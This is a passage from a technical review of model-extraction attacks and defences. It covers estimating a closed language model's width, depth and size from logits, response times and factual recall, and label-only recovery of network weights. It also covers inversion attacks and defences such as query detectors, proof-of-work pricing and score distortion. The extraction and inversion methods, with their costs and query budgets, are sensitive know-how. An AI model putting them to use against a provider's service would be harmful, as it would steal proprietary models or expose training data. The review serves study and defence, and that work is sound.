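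To make the common set large, the attacker looks for prompts that spread the probability over many possible next tokens. NightVision tries strings of five random characters drawn from emoji, Braille, Arabic, mathematical symbols and other groups, changes the best ones one character at a time, and keeps the 20,000 prompts whose most likely next token has the lowest probability. It also sets the temperature to 2, which flattens the distribution. For one good prompt, the 100 most likely tokens held 68% of the probability at the normal temperature and 14% at temperature 2. For a poor prompt, the figures were 95% and 34%, so a high temperature does not make up for a badly chosen prompt.

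The attacker then samples each prompt up to a million times. The resulting table still has gaps, so the program repeatedly deletes whichever row or column has the largest share of them until none are left.

As in the 2024 attacks, the final step estimates the number of independent directions in the table. Here the strengths of the directions decline smoothly into rounding noise instead of dropping sharply, so the program has to locate the bend in the curve. It first sets a lower and an upper bound around the bend, then takes the point of greatest curvature between them and rounds up to the next multiple of 128. For OLMo-3 7B, an open model 4,096 wide, the bounds were 3,585 and 4,730, and the estimate was close to the true width. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same width, the bounds were 1,655 and 3,077 even with the largest budget. Both were well below the true width, so the estimate had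 to be too low.

### Depth and size from response times

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can generate anything, and for long prompts most of that work consists of comparing every token with every other in each layer. Ellis and colleagues therefore model the time to the first token as

T ≈ β · L · ℓ² · d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the prompt's length and d the width. They fit β and α on open models whose designs are known. Then they time the target on prompts of various lengths, insert the estimated width and solve for L.

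To get from depth and width to size, they assume the proportions of a typical LLaMA model. With their default values, and leaving out a negligible term, the number of parameters is

P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

where V is the size of the vocabulary. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 128,256 tokens, this gives 8.0 billion, which is correct. The default proportions come from a model of that design, so it is the easiest possible case. Where a registry listed another model's true proportions, Ellis and colleagues used those, which an attacker facing an undisclosed design could not do.

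The formula also doesn't account for the many parallel blocks of a mixture-of-experts model. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30.5 billion parameters, it gives about 3.2 billion with the default proportions, even when width and depth are exactly right.

An error in the width estimate also causes errors in the depth and size estimates. The timing determines only the product of depth and width, so if the width estimate is 25% too low, the depth estimate is 33% too high and the main term of the size estimate is 25% too low.

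### How good the estimates are

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The mean error in width was 23%. Four width estimates were exact and 12 were within 10%. Given an accurate width, the mean errors in depth and size were both about 53% for models with at least 3 billion parameters. When they used NightVision's own width estimates for models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, the mean errors were about 40% in width, 25% in depth and 65% in size. Below 3 billion parameters, errors in depth and size often exceeded 100%.

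Width estimates for mixture-of-experts models had a mean error of only 9%. Ellis and colleagues suggest that routing each token through a few experts makes the independent directions appear sooner. Or the error may be low simply because the models were narrow. All the mixture-of-experts models tested were 2,048 wide or narrower, and narrow models need a smaller common set.

Rounding to multiples of 128 can move an estimate by at most 127, which is about 3% of a width of 4,096 but 12% of a width of 1,024. The rounding matters more for the four exact recoveries, because any raw estimate from 3,969 to 4,096 becomes exactly 4,096.

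Of the 32 models tested, 11 are 2,048 wide. Guessing 2,048 every time, without sending any queries, would have been exactly right for those 11, with a mean error of about 41% across all 32. NightVision roughly halves that error but gets fewer models exactly right. The dense models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in the test are all 3,584 or 4,096 wide, so a rough idea of a model's size can be a better guide to its width than the measurement. Knowing the common widths is also not enough to identify a model's width from a poor measurement. An estimate of 4,000 with a 40% margin is compatible with widths of 2,560, 3,072, 3,584, 4,096 and 5,120, all of which occur in open models.

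The attack is also expensive and slow. It typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, and the largest runs used about 800 billion. At $3 per million input tokens, the price Chauvin and colleagues used for GPT-4.1, 400 billion tokens would cost $1.2 million. The largest runs used 20 billion separate samples, which would take about 230 days to collect at a thousand per second.

Ellis and colleagues calculate that NightVision uses 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack, but this understates the gap. They counted the tokens NightVision needed to get within 30% of the true width, while the 2024 attack found the width exactly. They also compared NightVision with the top-1 version of that attack, reading every token in the vocabulary one by one. The top-5 version reads four logits per query and needs only part of the vocabulary. For OLMo-2-7B, those two differences would cut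 the older attack's token use by a factor of about 100, so NightVision would use over 3,000 times as many tokens instead of 33.

Removing logit bias therefore protected the width effectively, at least against the attacks known so far. Withdrawing log-probabilities as well makes attacks harder. An attacker could still estimate a token's probability by counting how often it appears, but for a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000, getting within 1% would take about a billion samples. Reasoning models add another obstacle, because hidden reasoning that varies from one sample to the next would change the hidden state behind each visible token. Ellis and colleagues switched reasoning off in the Qwen models so that the first token depended directly on the prompt, but GPT-6 Astra has no setting that does this.

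Response times are harder to withhold than log-probabilities. But the timing results come from single requests on graphics processors that the researchers controlled, and nobody has shown that they hold on a busy commercial service. Ellis and colleagues also tested no model wider than 4,096, whereas LLaMA 65B already had a width of 8,192.

### Estimating size from factual recall

A model's answers to factual questions reveal something about its size, and no restriction on probabilities affects them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) starts from earlier findings that language models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model can calculate a sum without having stored the answer, but it must have stored the year an obscure museum opened to give it. A model that answers more such questions correctly therefore probably has more parameters.

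Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones. To answer the hardest, a model must name, for example, the research field of a little-cited computer scientist and one real paper, system, institution or co-author. Li then tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and this relationship explained 91% of the variation. Li uses the same relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy.

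When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval runs from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.2. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The line was fitted to only two open models above a trillion parameters, so estimates in that range are less certain than the interval indicates.

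Each 5-percentage-point increase in accuracy doubles the estimated parameter count, so the estimate depends heavily on how readily a model declines to answer when uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, which would mean a fall from 892 to 236 billion parameters. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats the estimates for models that often decline to answer as lower limits. A provider could deliberately hide a model's size by making it refuse more often, but its customers would then get fewer correct answers.

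This attack is better than NightVision for estimating total size. It takes 1,400 questions and no special options, and it works on mixture-of-experts models, where accuracy follows the total number of parameters more closely than the number used for each token. Removing log-probabilities therefore does little to keep competitors from learning roughly how big a model is, though this attack doesn't reveal the model's width, depth or weights.

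### What users and auditors lost

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probabilities to check whether a provider had changed a model without saying so. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token and recorded its log-probabilities. These fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so they averaged several responses from each period and tested whether the difference between the averages was larger than chance would produce.

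In tests on 290 altered versions of five open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning or the removal of about one weight in a thousand. Comparing samples of generated text was equally reliable only when half the weights were missing. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the text comparison and $332 for a short mathematics test.

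The group then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect a fixed version. No provider confirmed a change. Two said they could not share details, and two did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

Auditors who lose log-probabilities have to go back to methods that cost about a thousand times as much and miss small changes. Lesser restrictions can also make each check more expensive. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface.

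OpenAI's first response to the 2024 attack was to stop logit bias from affecting the returned scores. This made the attack more expensive but didn't change the cost of this kind of audit, which never needed logit bias. Removing log-probabilities from newer models also blocks NightVision, an attack that would cost about a million dollars to produce a rough estimate of one number. But it removes the cheapest known way for customers to notice that a model has changed.

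## Does returning only labels, or fewer of them, stop a model from being copied?

In early experiments on small models, attackers who saw only a classifier's labels still built copies that nearly always agreed with the original, but they needed roughly 20 to 100 times as many queries as attackers who saw its scores. Researchers later recovered the weights of small neural networks from labels alone. Because withholding scores mainly forces attackers to send more queries, researchers have also looked for ways to detect, limit or charge for those queries.

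### What a label still tells an attacker

Consider a logistic regression with two features, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant β of 0.5. An attacker who doesn't know these numbers queries three points:

| Query | Returned probability | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 |

The first row gives β directly, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights. If the interface rounds probabilities to two decimal places, the attacker calculates 1.95, −0.98 and 0.49 instead, which barely moves the line where the copy switches from one label to the other.

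Now suppose the interface returns only "yes" or "no". The model answers "yes" wherever 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is positive, so it gives "no" at (−1, 0) and "yes" at (0, 0). The boundary must therefore cross the segment between these points. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Twenty queries locate the crossing, at x₁ = −0.25, to within about a millionth. The same search between (0, 0) and (0, 1) finds another crossing at x₂ = 0.5.

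The weighted sum is zero at both crossings, so w₁ = 4β and w₂ = −2β, and β is positive because the label at the origin is "yes". The attacker now knows the weights and the constant except for their common scale. A model with weights of 4 and −2 and a constant of 1 would give the same labels everywhere, but with more extreme probabilities. Returning only labels therefore hides this model's confidence but still lets the attacker copy its classifications.

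Models with more features or curved boundaries need more of these points. Tramèr and colleagues also tried adaptive retraining, in which the attacker trains a draft copy on random queries, queries the original on the inputs where the draft is least certain, and trains again. The table gives their average query counts for several types of model, and the range for decision trees.

| Model type | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only | Agreement with labels only |
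|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 827 | Over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 | Over 99.9% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 | 108,200 | 99.2% on test data |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | Gives no probabilities | 2,050 | Over 99% |
| Decision tree | 1,150 to 29,609 | Not tested | Not tested |

When the models returned scores, copies of both kinds of logistic regression matched the originals on every tested input, and copies of the neural network matched on more than 99.9%. To get the weights themselves from a two-class logistic regression, an attacker could use boundary searches like the one above, which took about 2,050 queries. Amazon then charged a hundredth of a cent per prediction, so even the 108,200 queries for the neural network would have cost about $11.

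Rounding the scores protected models less than removing them. For logistic regression with several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one that used only labels. Classification trees were more sensitive to rounding, because the attack on trees uses the exact score to recognise which branch an input has reached. For most of them, rounding to three or four places gave many branches the same score and seriously damaged the attack. Trees that predict a number, such as a price, were unaffected because the prediction itself identifies the branch.

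Returning only labels barely protects larger models that are built on public ones. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google had released for others to adapt. Their attacker also started from BERT and trained it on the victim's answers to sentences from Wikipedia, many with words replaced at random. With labels instead of probabilities, the copy's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3% on judging sentiment, from 77.8% to 77.1% on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and from 66.8% to 66.0% on yes-or-no questions. The copy already had BERT's general knowledge of language and only needed to learn the task.

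### Recovering a network's weights exactly

Researchers have used the geometry of ReLU networks to recover their weights, not only their behaviour. As the input moves along a straight line, the network's scores change at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off. At that point the neuron's input is exactly zero, which gives the attacker an equation for its weights.

An attacker who collects enough of these points can work out a neuron's weights up to an unknown factor. The attacker also needs the factor's sign, which determines which side the neuron is active on. A 2020 attack on networks with up to about 100,000 parameters had to find the signs by trying combinations, whose number doubles with every neuron. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a much faster method and demonstrated it on a network with about 1.25 million parameters. All these attacks needed precise scores.

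An attacker who sees only labels can't observe the change in rate, but Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) showed in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* that the boundaries between labels contain enough information to extract the network. A boundary is straight as long as no neuron switches, and it usually bends where one does.

Suppose a network has two inputs, and a neuron in its first layer switches on where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. A boundary between classes will generally have a corner where it crosses the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. To find a corner, the attacker follows a boundary in small steps, using binary searches to stay on it, until it turns. If the attacker finds corners at (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), a single line passes through all three. From that line, the attacker can work out that the neuron's two weights are equal and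 that its constant term is the negative of either weight.

With more inputs, the corners become flat surfaces with two fewer dimensions than the input space. The attacker measures the boundary's direction on either side of a bend, calculates where the two sides meet, and looks for other bends that could belong to the same neuron. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can compute its outputs, treat them as the inputs to the second layer, and continue through the network.

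To find a neuron's sign, the attacker walks along the boundary in both directions from a bend. On the side where the neuron is active, its changing output makes neurons in later layers change about 1.2 times as fast on average as on the other side, so the next bend usually comes sooner. Any single comparison can be wrong, so the attacker takes a majority vote over many bends.

Carlini and colleagues applied these steps to a network with 935,370 parameters and four hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The previous label-only attack had handled at most four neurons. The new experiment shows that each step works when the attacker has accurate inputs for it, but it was not a complete attack from outside. The software computed the boundary's directions from the model's own weights, assumed that earlier layers had been recovered perfectly, and skipped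 grouping bends by neuron, which would have taken weeks.

An attack runs in polynomial time if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that hard-label extraction does not always meet this condition. Some neurons in trained networks are active on almost every input. Because they rarely switch off, they leave almost no bends to find, yet later layers depend on their outputs. The number of queries needed to catch one switching off can grow exponentially with depth. To get around this, the team worked out these neurons' effect from the next layer's bends.

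A year later, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) published a complete label-only attack on trained deep networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They tested it on four networks that classify handwritten digits or items of clothing. Each had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and about 14,000 parameters. The attack recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1% of random inputs.

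Its new method for finding signs compares the angles between the boundary and the neuron's weights, and reuses bends the attacker has already collected. In a separate test on a larger network, with exact data and 50 bends per neuron, it found 506 of 510 signs, compared with 337 for the older walking method.

The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but agreement on real pictures could be different. The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for the networks with four hidden layers and 106 billion for those with six. At a thousand queries per second, the first would take about two months and the second more than three years. Nearly all the queries were used to find bends.

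Other researchers are making these attacks more efficient and reducing the assumptions they still rely on. *Normal Alignment* (2026) offers another improved method for finding signs without trying every combination. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) groups bends several orders of magnitude faster and extends the approach to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for images. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) considers attackers who don't know the network's design.

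### Why this does not reach production language models

The complete attack in 2026 relied on four assumptions: the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any list of real numbers as input, faces a fully connected ReLU network, and gets answers computed at high precision. Nearly all of these don't hold for a commercial language model. The provider may not publish the architecture. Users send tokens, so they can't move an input by a millionth to see which side of a boundary it falls on. Attention layers multiply parts of the input together, and the neurons often use smooth functions, so the network has no flat pieces separated by sharp bends. Providers also often run large models at reduced precision, and a randomly drawn token is a noisy label.

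LLaMA 7B also has about 500,000 times as many parameters as the networks that Ito and colleagues recovered without access to their internals.

Logit bias once removed part of this protection, because users could adjust it finely enough to find the last layer's logits by binary search. Users had no such control over the layers below. A language model can still be copied by training another model on the text it produces, since that requires neither the weights nor a search for exact boundaries.

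### Reconstructing training data from labels

Withholding scores might seem to protect against model inversion. The usual attack on a face classifier starts with a random image and changes it to increase the score for the person whose face the attacker wants to see. If the model returns only labels, most small changes to the image leave the label the same, so the attacker can't tell whether they helped.

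*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla et al., 2022) describes a way to choose a search direction using only labels. The attacker first trains an image generator on public photographs of other people. The generator turns a list of numbers into a face, and similar lists give similar faces. The attacker finds a list whose face the classifier labels as the target person, then queries the classifier with faces made from many lists at a fixed distance from it. If some of these faces get another label, the attacker moves away from their lists. Once all the faces get the target's label, the attacker increases the distance and repeats. This moves the search towards the middle of the region that the classifier assigns to the target, where the faces tend to resemble that person most.

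The reconstructed faces matched the target people more often than those from the score-based attack, and about as often as those from an attack with full access to the weights. Withholding scores therefore did not prevent recognisable reconstructions. The comparison doesn't show that scores are useless to an attacker, because the attacks used different algorithms.

Scores can still save an attacker many queries. In a study that Tramèr and colleagues used for comparison, an attacker with scores but no weights needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one face, or over 800,000 for all 40 people in the training set. Tramèr and colleagues instead copied the classifier with 41,216 queries, then inverted the copy on their own computer to reconstruct all 40 faces. A limit on queries per face would not have stopped them, because their copying queries did not target any particular person.

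### Detecting and limiting suspicious queries

A cap on queries per user could restrict honest customers, some of whom send millions, and an attacker can get around it by opening several accounts. Researchers have therefore tried to identify extraction from the queries themselves.

PRADA, a detector that Juuti and colleagues introduced in 2019, checks how a user's queries are spread out. For each new query, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier query with the same label, then tests whether these distances follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Distances between ordinary users' queries roughly follow one. Attackers who create queries by repeatedly altering earlier ones produce too many small or similar distances, which sets off an alarm. Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA detected all the extraction attacks known at the time, without false alarms.

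That test covered attackers who mixed natural images with synthetic ones. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* that PRADA does not work against attacks that use only natural images. It also examines only part of an attack that is spread over several accounts.

Another approach is to look for queries that make no sense. In their BERT study, Krishna and colleagues tested this on a model that answers questions about a paragraph. They trained a separate classifier to distinguish real questions from ones an attacker had assembled from Wikipedia text, and it was right 98.8% of the time. It also recognised almost all questions made of random words. They warn, however, that attackers could design nonsense questions that fool the classifier. An attacker who can collect real questions doesn't need nonsense ones at all.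 The provider could return a random answer to any query the classifier flags, but honest customers with unusual data might then receive random answers too.

A model that can mark questions as unanswerable has a similar defence built in. Krishna and colleagues tested one trained on a set in which 33.4% of the questions were unanswerable. It marked 97.2% of the random queries and 78.6% of the Wikipedia-based ones as unanswerable, so the copies had few real answers to learn from. On answerable questions, the original scored 82.1 out of 100 on F1, which measures how well an answer overlaps with the correct one. The copy trained on random queries scored 26.6, and the copy trained on Wikipedia-based ones scored 67.6.

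An attacker can get around this by sending more queries and discarding most of the "unanswerable" results. The model still answers about one in five Wikipedia-based queries and about one in 36 random ones. Krishna and colleagues estimated that about 88,000 queries to an ordinary question-answering model would cost $115. Collecting that many answers from the model that declines would cost roughly $540 with Wikipedia-based queries or $4,100 with random ones. They did not run this larger attack, so the quality of the resulting copy is unknown. But the defence depends on the price of queries as well as on the refusals.

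### Charging for queries with computation

Dziedzic and colleagues make suspicious queries take more computation instead of refusing them. Before a user can read an answer, their computer has to solve a puzzle based on a hash function, which turns any text into a seemingly random string of bits. The server sends some text, and the user's computer tries different endings until the hash begins with *k* zeros. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the expected work. The server can check the solution by computing one hash.

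The puzzle's difficulty depends on how much the user's queries appear to reveal. The provider estimates this by training up to 250 separate models, called teachers, on different parts of its data. A query gets a low score if the teachers agree on its label and a higher one if they disagree, because the answer then depends more on which data a teacher saw. The provider adds up each user's scores and compares the total with what an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference. With the settings used in the experiments, it doubled for about every 93 points.

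Dziedzic and colleagues report that this makes extraction up to 100 times as slow, while ordinary users wait less than twice as long. Their results for a CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 95.6% show how much the slowdown depends on the attacker's data:

| Source of queries | Number of queries | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user with relevant images | 9,000 | 148 | 182 | 65.7% |
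| Attacker with images of other things | 30,000 | 494 | 86,185 | 87.8% |
| Attacker with synthetic images | 20 million | 322,000 | 2,950,000 | 87.2% |
| Attacker with relevant images | 8,000 | 132 | 163 | 91.7% |

The puzzles make the attacker with unrelated images wait 174 times as long, but the total is still only about 24 hours. They delay the attacker with relevant images by just half a minute, and that attacker gets the best copy of all. This second attack, MixMatch, needs only labels from the victim and also learns from images the attacker never submits. On two other image collections, the puzzles added only 3% and 14% to its time.

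The defence is therefore most useful for specialised models whose input data are hard to obtain. Even there, it may penalise honest customers with unusual inputs. Attackers could also split their queries among accounts to keep each account's total low. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest charging for each query separately to prevent this, but did not test the idea.

### A theoretical limit on watching queries

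A result from cryptography suggests that some attacks can escape every practical detector, though better detectors might catch attacks that PRADA misses. In *Covert Learning* (2021), Canetti and Karchmer asked whether someone can learn a function by querying it without an observer discovering what they are learning. Karchmer applied the idea to model extraction in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023).

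The argument has four premises:

1. The defence only observes. It examines a user's queries and decides whether to keep answering, but does not alter the answers.
2. It accepts honest users, whose queries follow a known distribution, such as random strings of bits.
3. It runs in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time.
4. An attacker can learn the model with queries that no such program can distinguish from an honest user's.

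The defence cannot block this attacker noticeably more often than it blocks honest users, because it would then be a program that distinguishes the two kinds of queries, which contradicts the fourth premise. So it must either let the attacker continue or turn away honest users about as often as it blocks the attacker.

The difficult part is showing that such an attacker exists. Canetti and Karchmer based their proof on the learning parity with noise problem. A parity function checks whether an odd number of the bits in a secret subset of its input are 1. Working out which bits are in the subset is easy with enough correct examples, but appears to be very hard when some of the answers are wrong.

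To see how this helps to disguise a query, suppose the model computes the parity of the first and third bits of its input, and the attacker wants its answer for 1000. The attacker sends several random strings, including 0110 and 1011. Instead of sending 1000, the attacker combines it with these two, writing a 1 wherever an odd number of the three strings have one, and sends the result, 0101. The model answers 1 for 0110, 0 for 1011 and 0 for 0101. Parity answers combine by the same rule as the strings, so the answer for 1000 must be 1.

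In the real method, the attacker uses much longer strings and flips a few bits of the disguised query at random. These flips sometimes make the recovered answer wrong, so the attacker has to repeat the procedure, but they also make the query look random to anyone who doesn't know which strings went into it. Detecting the disguise would mean solving the parity problem. An attacker can learn a plain parity function from random queries, without this trick. The trick is useful for more complicated functions, such as decision trees, for which the known learning methods need carefully chosen queries.

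Karchmer's theorem covers models that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute. It assumes that learning parity with noise is hard even for programs that run in subexponential time. Nobody has proved this assumption, but cryptographers have long used it.

The theorem doesn't show that an attacker can covertly copy a neural network or a language model. Real users' photographs and sentences are nothing like random bit strings. Karchmer extended the result to inputs whose bits have different probabilities, but only if the bits are independent of one another and the function depends on very few of them. A polynomial number of queries may still be too many to make in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover defences that use more than the queries, such as charging for them, checking who the user is, or distorting the scores.

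For models the theorem doesn't cover, an attacker may not need cryptography to look like an honest user. One who uses MixMatch sends ordinary images from the same source as an honest user's, so a detector that examines only those images would find nothing unusual.

### What differential privacy does and does not bound

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about training data. In its simplest form, a training procedure satisfies it with parameter ε if adding or removing one training record changes the probability of any possible result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1. The guarantee holds whatever anyone does with the finished model, including extracting or inverting it.

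Differential privacy does not hide the model itself. Tramèr and colleagues describe a procedure that ignores its data and sets every weight of a logistic regression to zero. This satisfies differential privacy perfectly, because no record affects the result, but an attacker who sees the model's scores can recover the weights as easily as those of any other logistic regression. Protecting the weights would require a different guarantee, under which an attacker could not use queries to distinguish the real weights from similar ones. Tramèr and colleagues left open how to achieve that and how much privacy it could offer.

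The usual guarantee may also be weak against inversion. If a face classifier is trained on 20 photographs of the same person, each protected with ε = 1, the bound for all 20 together is e²⁰, or about 485 million. To protect the person's face, the provider would have to treat all 20 photographs as one record, which generally requires more noise during training and reduces accuracy.

The puzzle defence by Dziedzic and colleagues uses differential privacy only to measure the privacy loss from queries. It leaves the model's answers unchanged, so the measurement does not limit what an attacker can learn from them. Privacy loss is also an unreliable measure of how useful a query is for copying the model. On a collection of handwritten digits, an attack using MixMatch built a copy with 99.5% accuracy at a privacy loss of 2,047. Querying with unrelated photographs led to a higher privacy loss of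 5,301 but a slightly less accurate copy (98.7%).

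## Can a provider distort its scores so that copies fail?

Some honest users need a model's scores as well as its labels. A clinic's software, for example, might send a scan to a specialist whenever the top score is low. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to distort scores so that they remain useful to these users but reduce the accuracy of a copy trained on them. These distortions have cut a copy's accuracy by 20 percentage points or more when the attacker trained on the distorted scores directly. They achieve much less against attackers who use only the labels or correct the scores before training.

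### One altered answer

Suppose a classifier is given a picture of a dog and computes scores of 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "teapot". The provider could return 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 instead. A user who reads only the top label still gets "dog", but a copy trained on these scores learns to rank "teapot" above "wolf" for this picture.

Researchers usually measure distortion by adding up the sizes of the changes to the individual scores, which here gives 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. The largest possible value is 2. The distortion harms users who rely on the scores, because "dog" now has a lower score and the second-highest score goes to an absurd label.

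### Reverse sigmoid

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, proposed changing each score yⱼ by a fixed formula:

ŷⱼ = α · (yⱼ − β · (s(γ · s⁻¹(yⱼ)) − ½))

Here s is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), and s⁻¹ is its inverse. The provider chooses β, which sets the strength of the distortion, and γ, which sets its shape. The factor α makes the results add up to 1. The formula lowers scores above one half and raises those below it. With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, the scores (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) become (0.513, 0.303, 0.184).

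An attacker who knows the formula can't simply invert it, because different original scores can give the same result. With these settings, 0.1 and 0.018 both become 0.208 before the final rescaling.

Lee and colleagues tested the defence with 19,200 queries per attack. On CIFAR-10, copies agreed with an undefended model on 82% of test images and with a defended one on 40%. The defence lowered the model's accuracy from 75% to 73%, while the copy of the defended model was 36% accurate. On film reviews, agreement fell from 84% to 60%.

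Users of the scores lost far more than those accuracy figures suggest. For handwritten digits, each of the ten class scores changed by 0.17 on average, a total distortion of 1.7 out of a possible 2, so the scores kept little of their original information beyond the top label.

### Prediction poisoning

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, choose each alteration for its effect on the copy's training. Training changes a copy's weights in small steps, each in the direction that most quickly improves its match to the answers it has received. Let *G* be a matrix with one row per class, holding the direction that most quickly raises the logarithm of the copy's score for that class. The step for an answer *y* then points along Gᵀy. The defence looks for an altered answer ỹ that solves

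maximise the angle between Gᵀỹ and Gᵀy, subject to Σₖ |ỹₖ − yₖ| ≤ ε

where ε is the distortion budget. The provider can't see the copy, so it calculates *G* from a stand-in network with random weights. It considers putting all the probability on each class in turn and picks the class that would turn the step furthest. Then it moves the real answer towards that extreme until it has used up the budget.

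Suppose a copy currently gives "dog", "wolf" and "teapot" equal scores and can adjust its three logits directly. An answer of pure "teapot" would turn its step by 143°, compared with 97° for pure "wolf" and 23° for pure "dog", so the provider picks "teapot". With a budget of 0.45, the provider returns (0.45, 0.225, 0.325), which turns the step by about 50° and keeps "dog" as the top label. With a budget of 0.9, it returns (0.3, 0.15, 0.55), which turns the step by 122°. The copy then gets worse at matching the true answer, but the honest user also receives "teapot" as the top label for a dog.

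The strongest attack Orekondy and colleagues tested was KnockoffNets, which sends the service unrelated images and trains a copy on the answers. They used 50,000 images. On handwritten digits, the defence reduced the copy's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8% and the service's own accuracy by less than one percentage point. On images of 200 bird species, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the service's fell by two points.

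The defence slows a copy's training at practical budgets but doesn't reverse it. On CIFAR-10, a budget of about 1 turned the training steps by 25° on average, even when the researchers calculated *G* from the copy's actual weights. Only the maximum distortion of 2 pushed the average past 90°. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) replaced the search with an algorithm that provably finds the best alteration for a closely related objective, and this algorithm disturbed the copy's training more.

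### Adaptive misinformation

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, save the distortion for inputs that look unfamiliar. Their reasoning is that many attackers lack relevant data and have to send unrelated or synthetic images, on which the model is usually less confident. The service returns

y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x), with α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(m − τ)))

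where f is the real model, f̂ is a second network trained to give wrong answers, m is the real model's top score and τ is a threshold. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, which makes α behave almost like a switch. If τ is 0.5, the user receives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) unchanged. If τ is 0.7, the user receives only the wrong network's answer. To sharpen the distinction, they also train the real model to give roughly equal scores to all classes on images from outside its task.

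They report that the defence reduced copies' accuracy by up to 40 points while lowering accuracy for honest users by less than half a point. The loss for honest users was larger in their most striking comparison, on pictures of 17 kinds of flower. With the service's accuracy at about 91%, the copy reached 14.3% under their defence and 63.6% under prediction poisoning. The undefended model's accuracy was 98.2%, so each defence lowered accuracy for honest users by about seven points.

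Like the computational puzzles, this distortion mainly harms honest users with unusual inputs, while an attacker with relevant images receives mostly correct answers.

*MisGUIDE* (Gurve, Behera and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to services that return only labels. It uses a separate image model to recognise unfamiliar inputs and returns random labels for some of them.

### ModelGuard

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, set out to resist adaptive attacks. They measure how much the altered answers Ŷ reveal about the original answers Y by their mutual information, I(Y; Ŷ), and try to make it as small as possible:

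minimise I(Y; Ŷ), subject to Σₖ |ŷₖ − yₖ| ≤ ε and an unchanged top label

The reason for this choice is a lower limit on the attacker's error. For N answers with C scores each, any method of recovering the originals has an expected total squared error of at least

(NC / 2πe) · exp(2h / NC)

where h is the uncertainty about the originals that remains once the attacker has seen the altered answers. Lower mutual information means a higher h, and so a larger unavoidable error.

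The practical version, ModelGuard-S, does this by giving many different answers the same scores. For each top label, the provider keeps an ordered list of score vectors. When the model computes a new answer, the provider returns the first vector on the list that is within the distortion budget. If none is, it adds the new answer to the end of the list and returns it unaltered.

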